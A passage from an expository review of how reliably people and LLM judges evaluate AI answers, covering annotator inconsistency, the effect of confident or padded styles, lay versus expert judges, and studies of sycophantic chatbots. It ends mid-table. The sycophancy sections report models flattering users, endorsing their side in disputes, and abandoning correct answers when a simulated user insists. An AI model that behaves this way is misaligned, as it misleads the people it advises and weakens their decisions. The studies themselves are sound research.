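The two tax specialists gave identical scores for the outcome of all 28 issues, but for only 64.3% of the issues when they judged whether the model had stated the issue too broadly or too narrowly. The sample is small, but the pattern is similar to that in medicine, where agreement also depended heavily on the question. Asking physicians about correctness instead of difficulty changed the coefficient by more than the gap between law and the arts in the study of research reports. A single figure for "agreement in medicine" would therefore mean little without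 the question that the judges answered.

### When one person judges the same thing twice

Two judges may disagree because they want different things, or because each answers partly at random. Asking the same judge the same question again helps separate these explanations. A judge with a settled taste for short answers will choose the short one both times, while a judge who guesses between two answers will repeat the first choice only half the time.

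Survey researchers have long known that people can fail this test. Ghafouri and colleagues begin with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, could be close to random. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*.

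A *constructed preference* is one that people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people make different choices when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Unlike a non-attitude, it contains some information about what the person cares about, but their answer could change with the wording or the day.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two collections of ratings to test whether a person's scores were consistent across similar prompts. PRISM contains people's scores for models' replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful various prompts are. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts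 in a person's scores. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

These percentages don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because in 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the prompts were identical but the replies were not, and a person can reasonably like one reply and dislike another. Only 44 of the 136 had the same prompt, reply and model. To calculate a retest rate, one would also need to know how many of the 683 pairs were identical in all three ways.

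PRISM also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by about 59 points or more on average to produce that average, but the average difference for the 44 identical cases was 35.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four, the prompts differ in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a description of cruelty should be. Even on the three pairs that PluriHarms considers equivalent, where only the wording changed, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30.

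One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request. But annotators may have seen a real difference between the two versions. The average score was 79.6 for the first and 64.7 for the second, which mentioned maximising power output and could sound more like an engineering problem.

The researchers then classified the 44 identical cases from PRISM by reading them:

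| Type of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or carelessness | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
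| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion | 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases were selected because their scores were inconsistent, so the table's 57% share of non-attitudes can't be generalised to PRISM as a whole, let alone to all human feedback. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They called an unstable score a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason for a preference, and unsurprisingly they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries in that group.

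Their most worrying result is that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If their inconsistency were just random error around a shared opinion, removing them shouldn't shift the average like this.

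But the limits of the scale could also explain this. Someone who thinks most of the prompts are very harmful will give many scores near 100, where there is little room to vary, while someone with a more permissive view will use the middle of the scale and have more room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators could remove a real minority opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves models trained on the ratings.

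### Objections to the study of inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues answer six objections.

Carelessness is the simplest explanation for the annotators' inconsistencies, but it is incomplete. The researchers point out that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content. However, a person can pass an attention check and still lose interest later in the task.

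The second objection, that errors average out over many ratings, holds for random errors but not for shared bias, where the errors have a common direction. Random non-attitudes do average out, but they increase the number of votes needed. Suppose 60% of people with a real preference favour Model A, but half of all votes are coin tosses. Model A's share falls to 55%, and confirming its lead takes about four times as many votes. Constructed preferences are a more serious problem for a ranking, because a wording or layout that favours one model will favour it in every vote.

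Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types of response need different treatment. They accept that better models of noise exist, such as ones that estimate how reliable each annotator is, and statisticians might respond that these models are enough. But a larger error term doesn't distinguish a person who has no preference from one whose preference depends on the wording.

The other objections are more practical. Repeating questions costs money, but the researchers think a small set of repeated items would be enough to learn something, though they admit that nobody knows the minimum. Developers may rely less on human preferences as they train models on tasks with checkable answers, but people will still have to judge what is acceptable, helpful or safe. The problem may also be rare or have little effect on the finished models, but the researchers reply that it clearly occurs in two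 widely used datasets and that its wider extent is still unknown.

They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than answering the abstract questions that Converse studied. The PRISM and PluriHarms scores are both ratings, so the results are more direct evidence against rating scales and judgements of harm than against pairwise preferences between a good answer and a bad one. However, rankings of the best models depend mostly on pairs where neither answer is obviously bad, and preferences are most likely to be weak in those cases.

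### When ratings and choices favour different models

People's preferences can be unsettled enough to depend on the form of the question. In the early 1970s, psychologists found that people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

*Peering Through Preferences* found that the order implied by ratings disagreed with the direct choice between two answers in 58% of comparisons by people and 59.4% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model used as an LLM judge. With only two possible outcomes, random answers would disagree 50% of the time, so these figures presumably include cases where the ratings or the choices were tied. Even so, the ratings revealed surprisingly little about which answer would win.

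Part of the conflict seems to come from people using different criteria when they rate answers and when they compare them. Annotators gave higher ratings to answers packed with more information, but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly. Seeing both answers may make contradictions easier to notice. In the warfarin example, a reader has no particular reason to doubt Model B's long answer until they see the other answer and realise that at least one of the two is wrong.

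The conflict also affected which model won. The researchers trained one scoring model on ratings and another on direct choices. Each scoring model then picked the best of several candidate answers to a prompt, which gave the study two systems to compare. The system trained on choices did better when people compared the systems' answers with a reference answer, but not when they rated the answers from 1 to 7. The evaluation therefore seemed to favour the system trained on the same form of feedback.

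Neither form is always right. Chatbot users usually see one answer, so a rating is closer to their experience. A direct comparison may make them care about differences they would never have noticed, although noticing more is an advantage when judging accuracy. An evaluator choosing between two models could collect both forms on a sample of prompts. If the winner differs between the two forms, the result depends on the method, and a ranking based on either form alone would not show this.

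### What agreement can show

The pathologists' ratings illustrate how much the cause of low agreement matters. Each pathologist might have given different scores a week later. They may have understood the scale differently, so that one gave a clumsy but correct explanation a 3 and another gave it a 4. Or some may prefer brief explanations and others thorough ones. Kawai and colleagues think that both medical judgement and stylistic taste played a part, and suggest adapting such systems to each hospital or pathologist.

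Adapting them would waste effort if the ratings were mostly noise. Evaluators could ask each pathologist to rate a few explanations twice, which would show how much of the variation is random. They could also collect separate scores for medical errors and for style, which would make it clearer what the pathologists disagree about. If they still disagreed about style, and each kept the same preferences across cases, taste would best explain the disagreement. More raters would help with noise but wouldn't settle a difference in taste, whether between pathologists or between age groups.

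When there is a correct answer, disagreement limits how accurate judges can be. If two people disagree about whether an answer is correct, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. The physicians disagreed about 15.9% of the answers on average, so their average accuracy can't have been higher than about 92%.

Judges who agree with each other can still be inaccurate, and so can a judge who scores consistently. Thede and colleagues had seven LLM judges score some of the answers five times, and most of the repeated scores were identical. Yet one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had a weighted kappa of only 0.34 with the clinicians' average scores for open recommendations.

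The physicians' agreement has a similar weakness, because all ten could see the same flashcard. They could overrule it, and its answer had been peer reviewed. But if a card was out of date and nobody noticed, all ten would have marked a correct answer as wrong, and the study would have recorded perfect agreement.

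## Experiments that change the style of an answer

Unlike agreement studies, experiments can reveal an error that every judge overlooks. Researchers change an answer's tone, length or agreement with the user, and see whether people's judgements change too. For example, if Model B wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, rewriting its answer in a hesitant tone wouldn't correct the error, so judges of accuracy should mark both versions equally wrong.

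An experiment that changes the style of an answer needs an independent measure of quality, such as an answer key. It also needs a rewrite that changes only the style, which is hard to do. A model told to sound unsure may leave out a drug dose or decline to answer, and judges would be right to mark that answer down.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo ran the founding experiment of this kind for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models from 2023. They first studied ordinary answers. Four models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers added human-written versions, for a total of 900 texts. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

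- harmful content
- faulty grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow the required format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency, which means misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Using a separate group mattered because people who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely.

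The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. They used a Lasso regression, which pulls all the weights towards zero and drops the weakest. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights, and four types had a weight of zero.

The zeros mean little, because those four errors were rare. In a standard Lasso with the study's penalty, an error found in 1% of answers gets no weight unless it lowers the score by about a full point. But the penalty doesn't explain why factual errors counted for less than refusals, since it reduced the weight of refusals more, because they were rarer. The raters either didn't notice factual errors or didn't much mind them.

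The researchers also showed crowdworkers some answers under the wrong request, with instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A correct recipe, for example, is still correct below a question about bicycles. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as false and self-contradictory. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a bad first impression affects other judgements. Asking about each error separately therefore doesn't make the judgements fully independent.

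For the main experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Because these instructions could change the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals.

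| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Inconsistencies found by crowdworkers | Inconsistencies found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. In a benchmark based on the crowdworkers' error marks, the authoritative answers would have ranked as the most accurate. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers. Their median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading and checking each pair.

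The researchers' own figures come from small samples. The percentages for factual errors correspond to 6 of 48 cautious answers, 12 of 59 ordinary ones and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, so the higher error rate in authoritative answers than in cautious ones may be due to chance. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in authoritative answers.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers served as their own experts and knew what they were testing. Greater strictness alone could explain a constant gap between them and the crowdworkers, but not one that grows as answers become more assertive. Outside fact-checkers who didn't know the hypothesis would have given stronger evidence.

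Complex language had less effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones, while the researchers found them in 18.6% and 25.0%.

Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. Good answers may sound more assertive. The assertiveness rating was also for how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a better answer is presumably more persuasive.

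The hidden instructions give some evidence about cause, since authoritative answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. A low score for that answer is fair. The missed errors are therefore better evidence of a confounder than the overall scores, though they cover only three kinds of everyday writing.

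### Longer explanations and padded answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and varying only the explanation. It used exam and trivia questions with known answers. In the second experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence and was either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

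People trusted an answer more when its wording was confident and when its explanation was longer. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence.

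Most participants didn't know enough to check the reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. They were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. Trusting a newer model would lead to fewer errors on average, but a reader who can't check the reasoning would still have trouble spotting its mistakes.

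Making an answer more believable doesn't necessarily make people prefer it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences directly. A model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Judges compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting should have been similar in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

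The majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, the one with more jargon in 20.9%, and the more flattering one in about half. Only structured formatting, such as lists, was clearly popular. People chose it about as often as the study's automated scoring models, which picked it 89.5% of the time. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

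The result for length seems to conflict with what Steyvers and colleagues found, but the added words were different. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the model to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which produces padding, and their judges could see the shorter version next to it. In the earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the longer explanations gave reasons that the bare statements lacked, and nobody saw two versions of the same explanation.

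The jargon result shows why experiments are needed. In a sample of ordinary preference data, people chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time, far more often than in the experiment. Jargon in ordinary answers probably comes with other qualities, such as more detailed knowledge. For the same reason, the success of long, heavily formatted answers in public votes doesn't by itself show that voters like length or formatting.

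The judges often disagreed about length and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues left out ties and three-way splits, and reported an agreement rate that counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. We calculate from this rate that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Judges choosing at random between the two answers would all agree on 25% of pairs, although some of the divided votes may have included a tie. The majority still preferred the shorter answer in 59 of 89 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance, but we could learn little from a single judge's vote on such a pair.

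### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. The judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* read flattery meant for somebody else, such as a person who had suggested that modern art is lazy. People may react differently when they are flattered themselves.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done.

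Participants in the three experiments rated the supportive replies 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points higher in quality on a 7-point scale. The supportive replies also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. If good advice helps people repair their relationships, participants gave the worse advice higher ratings.

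A warm, informal tone had no detectable effect on the quality ratings, so the difference came from the replies' conclusions. The same replies scored 0.64 points higher when participants thought a person had written them, so evaluators comparing people with models should hide who wrote each answer.

These experiments had no neutral condition. According to the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The gap in ratings might therefore reflect a dislike of condemnation as much as a liking for flattery. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

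In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model: an ordinary version with no special instructions, and versions told to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. On neutral exam questions, all four were about equally accurate.

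Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it on 5-point scales. The objective version got the lowest scores for respect and satisfaction. Its average for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ratings therefore didn't distinguish a model that usually kept its correct answers from one that almost always abandoned them.

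However, the accuracy test and the ratings came from different tasks. The participants never saw the chatbot abandon a correct answer, so they didn't knowingly choose inaccuracy. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. In a separate writing task, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions, and an LLM judge found no significant difference in the quality of their final drafts.

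More flattery isn't always more persuasive. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when the replies became openly sycophantic. Flattery can still attract users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company can therefore use these choices to learn which chatbot people want to use, but would need another measure of how well it advises them.

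The effect on ordinary preference data seems to be smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices, including Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A preference for agreement isn't always a bias, since people who are right should be told so.

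### When tone and length are part of quality

Tone can also matter for its own sake, because advice does little good if nobody listens to it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used replies that told the writers of the same kind of Reddit post that they were in the wrong. They had models rewrite these replies to acknowledge the writer's point of view without changing the verdict. The length barely changed. On a 7-point scale, 200 participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals, and the rewritten model replies 0.13 points higher.

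The gain for human comments was 1.66 points among participants who agreed that the person was wrong, so sympathy with the person doesn't explain it. Participants also thought the person would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies, although the researchers didn't test whether anyone did. The human comments were often harsh, and the rewrites may also have been more fluent. Model replies are usually polite already, which could explain both their small gain and why Cheng and colleagues found no effect of warmth on quality ratings.

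Rewarding a considerate tone could still shift a model's verdicts towards the user. Isley and colleagues found this shift when they directly told two models to be more receptive. It almost disappeared when a model first reached its verdict and then rewrote the reply. An evaluator who wants considerate but independent advice should therefore score the tone and the verdict separately.

A confident tone is useful if readers can use it to judge how likely the answer is to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. People's judgements were more accurate in the subset of cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. An evaluator has to check many of a model's answers to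 find out whether it says "I am sure" only when it is usually right, because a preference between two answers can't show this.

Length can be judged in a similar way. An extra sentence improves the warfarin answer if it explains which headaches need urgent care, but not if it praises the question. In a score meant only to predict customers' choices, though, even padding and flattery should count if they sway customers too.

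None of these experiments made the same changes to answers in medicine, law, programming and fiction, so we can only infer where style misleads judges most. Confidence and length are probably most misleading when readers can't check an answer themselves, as with many medical and legal questions. But people also miss errors they could easily check. The crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* missed many inconsistencies with a request that was on their screen. Judges who read code without running it may likewise trust a confident explanation.

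Flattery most easily sways judgements of personal advice, because the judge wants a particular answer and there is no agreed correct answer to check it against. When both the top Reddit comment and a model had judged someone to be in the wrong, Isley and colleagues' participants still disagreed 27% of the time. In fiction, by contrast, making a narrator more hesitant or a story twice as long changes the work itself, so a change in readers' ratings wouldn't be evidence of bias.

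## Comparisons of lay and expert judges in different domains

Most judges in the style experiments were members of the public, who often couldn't check what they were reading. An obvious remedy is to hire experts, meaning people with professional training in the domain. Several studies gave similar tasks to lay and expert judges, and the results differ greatly between translation, emotional support and fiction.

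Lay and expert judges can disagree because experts see errors that lay judges miss, such as dangerous advice about warfarin that a pharmacist would spot. Their tastes can also differ, as when a poet admires a difficult poem that most readers find dull. Expert scores are more valid when the disagreement comes from missed errors, but when it comes from taste, expert scores only show what a different audience likes.

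The most direct way to tell whether a lay judge missed an error or has different tastes from an expert is to point out the supposed error and ask the judge to choose again. Someone who had overlooked a bleeding risk would probably change their choice, while a reader who learns that a phrase is a cliché may still enjoy it. Some people would switch just to please the experimenter, so the test should also point out a few invented errors as a control.

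Researchers can also compare scores for texts with and without errors. If lay judges are missing errors, their scores should match the experts' on flawless texts and differ more as the number of errors increases. A difference in taste should affect the scores for flawless texts too. Experts are sometimes wrong, so it helps if researchers can verify their corrections, for instance by looking up a drug interaction.

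### Translation

WMT is an annual conference with a competition for translation systems. For years, researchers and crowdworkers judged the entries because professional translators cost more. Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professionals to judge top systems from the 2020 competition again, alongside translations written by people (*Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021). In the official results for Chinese to English, crowdworkers had ranked a human translation below all eight machine systems in the comparison, but the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine system.

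However, the official crowdworkers had a harder task because they compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues therefore also recruited new crowdworkers, who saw the original and rated translations on the same scale as a group of professionals, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | Average from crowdworkers | Average from professionals |
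|---|---|---|
| English to German: best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German: freely paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| English to German: professionals' top machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| English to German: professionals' bottom machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| Chinese to English: best human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English: crowdworkers' top machine system | 5.11 | 3.98 |

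For English to German, crowdworkers and professionals nearly agreed about the best human translation but were about a point and a half apart on the weakest machine system, as we would expect if crowdworkers miss errors. A second group of professionals marked individual errors, and the machine systems lost about four times as many points for mistranslated words and phrases as the two ordinary human translations. Such errors are hardly a matter of taste, since anyone who knows both languages can check them.

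Crowdworkers and professionals ranked the ten English to German translations similarly (Kendall's tau of about 0.87), but they agreed much less on the Chinese to English ranking (tau of only about 0.2). The Chinese to English machine systems were close in quality, and each sentence got one rating from a crowdworker but three from professionals, so random error probably explains part of the disagreement.

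The result for the paraphrased translation is harder to interpret. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could without changing its meaning. Crowdworkers ranked it below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same preference in German-to-English translations from 2022. This apparent preference may come from caution, since a judge who isn't sure whether a free translation keeps the meaning may mark it down. If so, the professionals' advantage is that they can recognise a correct translation when its wording is unusual.

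*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and made very few corrections. The lack of corrections suggests that the crowdworkers missed errors, although badly paid workers may also leave errors they have noticed.

Professionals also differ in taste. One of the six who marked errors for Freitag and colleagues often used the label for awkward style, and another hardly ever used it. These differences matter more as systems improve and clear errors become rarer.

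These systems are now six years old, and WMT has since moved to professional translators who read the original text. In 2025 it invited entries for 30 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) calls in its subtitle for an end to easy test sets. For this year's competition, WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive" human evaluation, which compares systems' translations with each other. It also planned to have people judge every system except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones.

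For the human scores, annotators rate each translation and mark its faulty parts. According to the companion task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026), any reference translations are machine output that people have edited or software has selected. The competition therefore no longer offers a simple test of whether judges can recognise a translator's own work.

### Emotional support

Even experts may disagree about what a reply is doing in emotional support, whereas a mistranslation is wrong whoever reads it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people in distress, using 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

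With a clinical psychologist, they defined nine things a reply can do, which fell into three groups in a statistical analysis:

- **soothing**, such as telling the user that their feelings are understandable
- **reframing**, such as suggesting another interpretation of what happened
- **endorsing**, such as agreeing that the user's sister is selfish.

Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 replies, first deciding whether each of the nine was present and then rating its strength from 1 to 4. The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the version with no instructions, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations. But the friend endorsed more (by 0.21) and reframed slightly less (by 0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more (by 0.22). The friend's extra endorsement came mainly from agreeing with the user's account of events and moral judgements.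 It didn't involve more emotional language, so it is hard for a reader to notice from the tone.

Chi and colleagues then compared lay and expert judges on a small sample. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults judged those 60 replies and 30 others, with about three people judging each reply. The lay judges used a simplified version of the same list, so they knew what to look for.

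The lay majority detected 18 (60%) of the 30 endorsements that both clinically trained raters had marked. When both trained raters marked a type of endorsement as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues conclude that lay evaluation has a blind spot for endorsement, but the figures for the other behaviours complicate that conclusion.

| Behaviour | Lay majority marked it when both experts did | Lay majority marked it when neither expert did | Difference | Kappa between the two experts |
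|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 46 points | 0.40 |

The difference between the two lay percentages is almost the same for all three behaviours. Lay judges therefore seem to have distinguished replies with endorsement from those without it about as well as they did for soothing, but they were less willing to say that endorsement was present. Perhaps they required stronger agreement than the experts did before counting a reply as endorsement. A few clear examples might bring their answers closer to the experts'.

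The experts' agreement with each other is another reason for caution. Their kappa for endorsement was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value is near the bottom of that range, the experts hardly shared a standard by which to judge lay people. Using only the 30 cases that both experts marked helps, because it removes the most doubtful ones. But a third expert might have missed some of those cases too, and without one we can't tell how much of the lay judges' 40% miss rate is due to a lack of training. The sample is also small, so the interval for the detection rate is wide, from 42% to 75%.

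Agreement between the average lay score and the average expert score was 0.41 for endorsement, about the same as between the two experts. For soothing it was 0.53, compared with 0.80 between the experts. Comparing averages makes the lay judges look better, but by this measure they fell short most clearly on soothing.

The lay judges also agreed very little with each other. The intraclass correlation for a single judge's endorsement score was 0.08, which implies a reliability of only about 0.21 for the average of three judges' scores. Some of the missed endorsements may therefore be random errors that a larger panel would correct.

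The lay judges rated the three versions as about equally helpful and found none clearly more desirable. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness ratings were 2.73 for the version with no special instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The judges could tell the versions apart to some extent, guessing correctly 48% of the time, when chance was 33%. In a ranking based on their ratings, the versions would be tied, although one agreed with users more than another.

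We don't know whether experts would have ranked the replies differently, because the experts recorded what the replies did but not which was best. A clinician might also have found the friend and the therapist equally helpful. The differences in endorsement were modest, and Chi and colleagues accept that agreement can be the right response when somebody has treated the user unfairly.

An expert who objects to endorsement is predicting that it will harm the user. This is plausible for personal conflicts, since supportive replies made people less willing to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Chi and colleagues didn't follow any users, and their judges read about strangers' problems. A study that tracked people after each kind of reply could show whether the experts are seeing a real danger or prefer a particular style of counselling.

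### Poetry

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed data from Porter and Machery's widely reported 2024 study of poems. In one part of the 2024 study, 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who had written them. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five were ChatGPT-3.5's imitations of other poets. The imitations averaged 5.30 for quality on a 7-point scale, and the human poems averaged 4.18.

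Few of the participants in the study read poetry often. Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred the AI poems partly because these were easier to understand. When other participants tried to guess who had written each poem, they used the phrase "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. The preference for AI poems is evidence about taste if readers understood the human poems and still liked them less. But if they gave up on a poem by Eliot after one reading, they may have missed qualities they would have enjoyed with more time or a few notes.

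*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) argues that the human poems are still better. Davis, a computer scientist, found hardly any original thought or metaphor in the 50 AI poems in the full collection, and showed that their form was monotonous. A rule based only on stanzas and rhyme schemes could correctly identify about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. Anyone can confirm that the AI poems repeat a few forms, so lay readers who didn't notice this missed a real feature of the poems. Whether the repetition makes a poem worse depends on the reader, and someone who sees only one poem can't be bored by it. Davis accepts that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable".

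However, Davis knew which poems came from ChatGPT, and beliefs about authorship affect ratings of poems, just as they affect ratings of advice. In Porter and Machery's study, people who saw a famous poet's name above the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who were told that an AI program had written them. Davis also recalls a classic experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, who gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. The students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, and some of them praised work that George Orwell later called "spurious bombast".

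*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2018 test of the poetry system Deepspeare, with crowdworkers and one expert as judges. The AI poems did better on rhyme and metre, and the human poems did better on emotion and readability. With only one expert, we can't separate expert judgement from that person's taste.

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) compares how Claude 3 Opus and non-experts ranked 90 poems, each from a good, medium or bad category. The model's rankings matched these categories more closely than the non-experts' did. The study treats the categories as the ground truth, which assumes that a reader who enjoys a "bad" poem is mistaken.

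### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave lay and expert readers the same passages of fiction without saying who or what had written them. For the study, 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o by training separate versions of it on the complete works of 30 of these authors.

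The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI. The writers never judged their own work. For writing quality, the judges chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. The study reports odds ratios, which imply the following shares of choices for the AI passage.

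| Comparison with human writers | Trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
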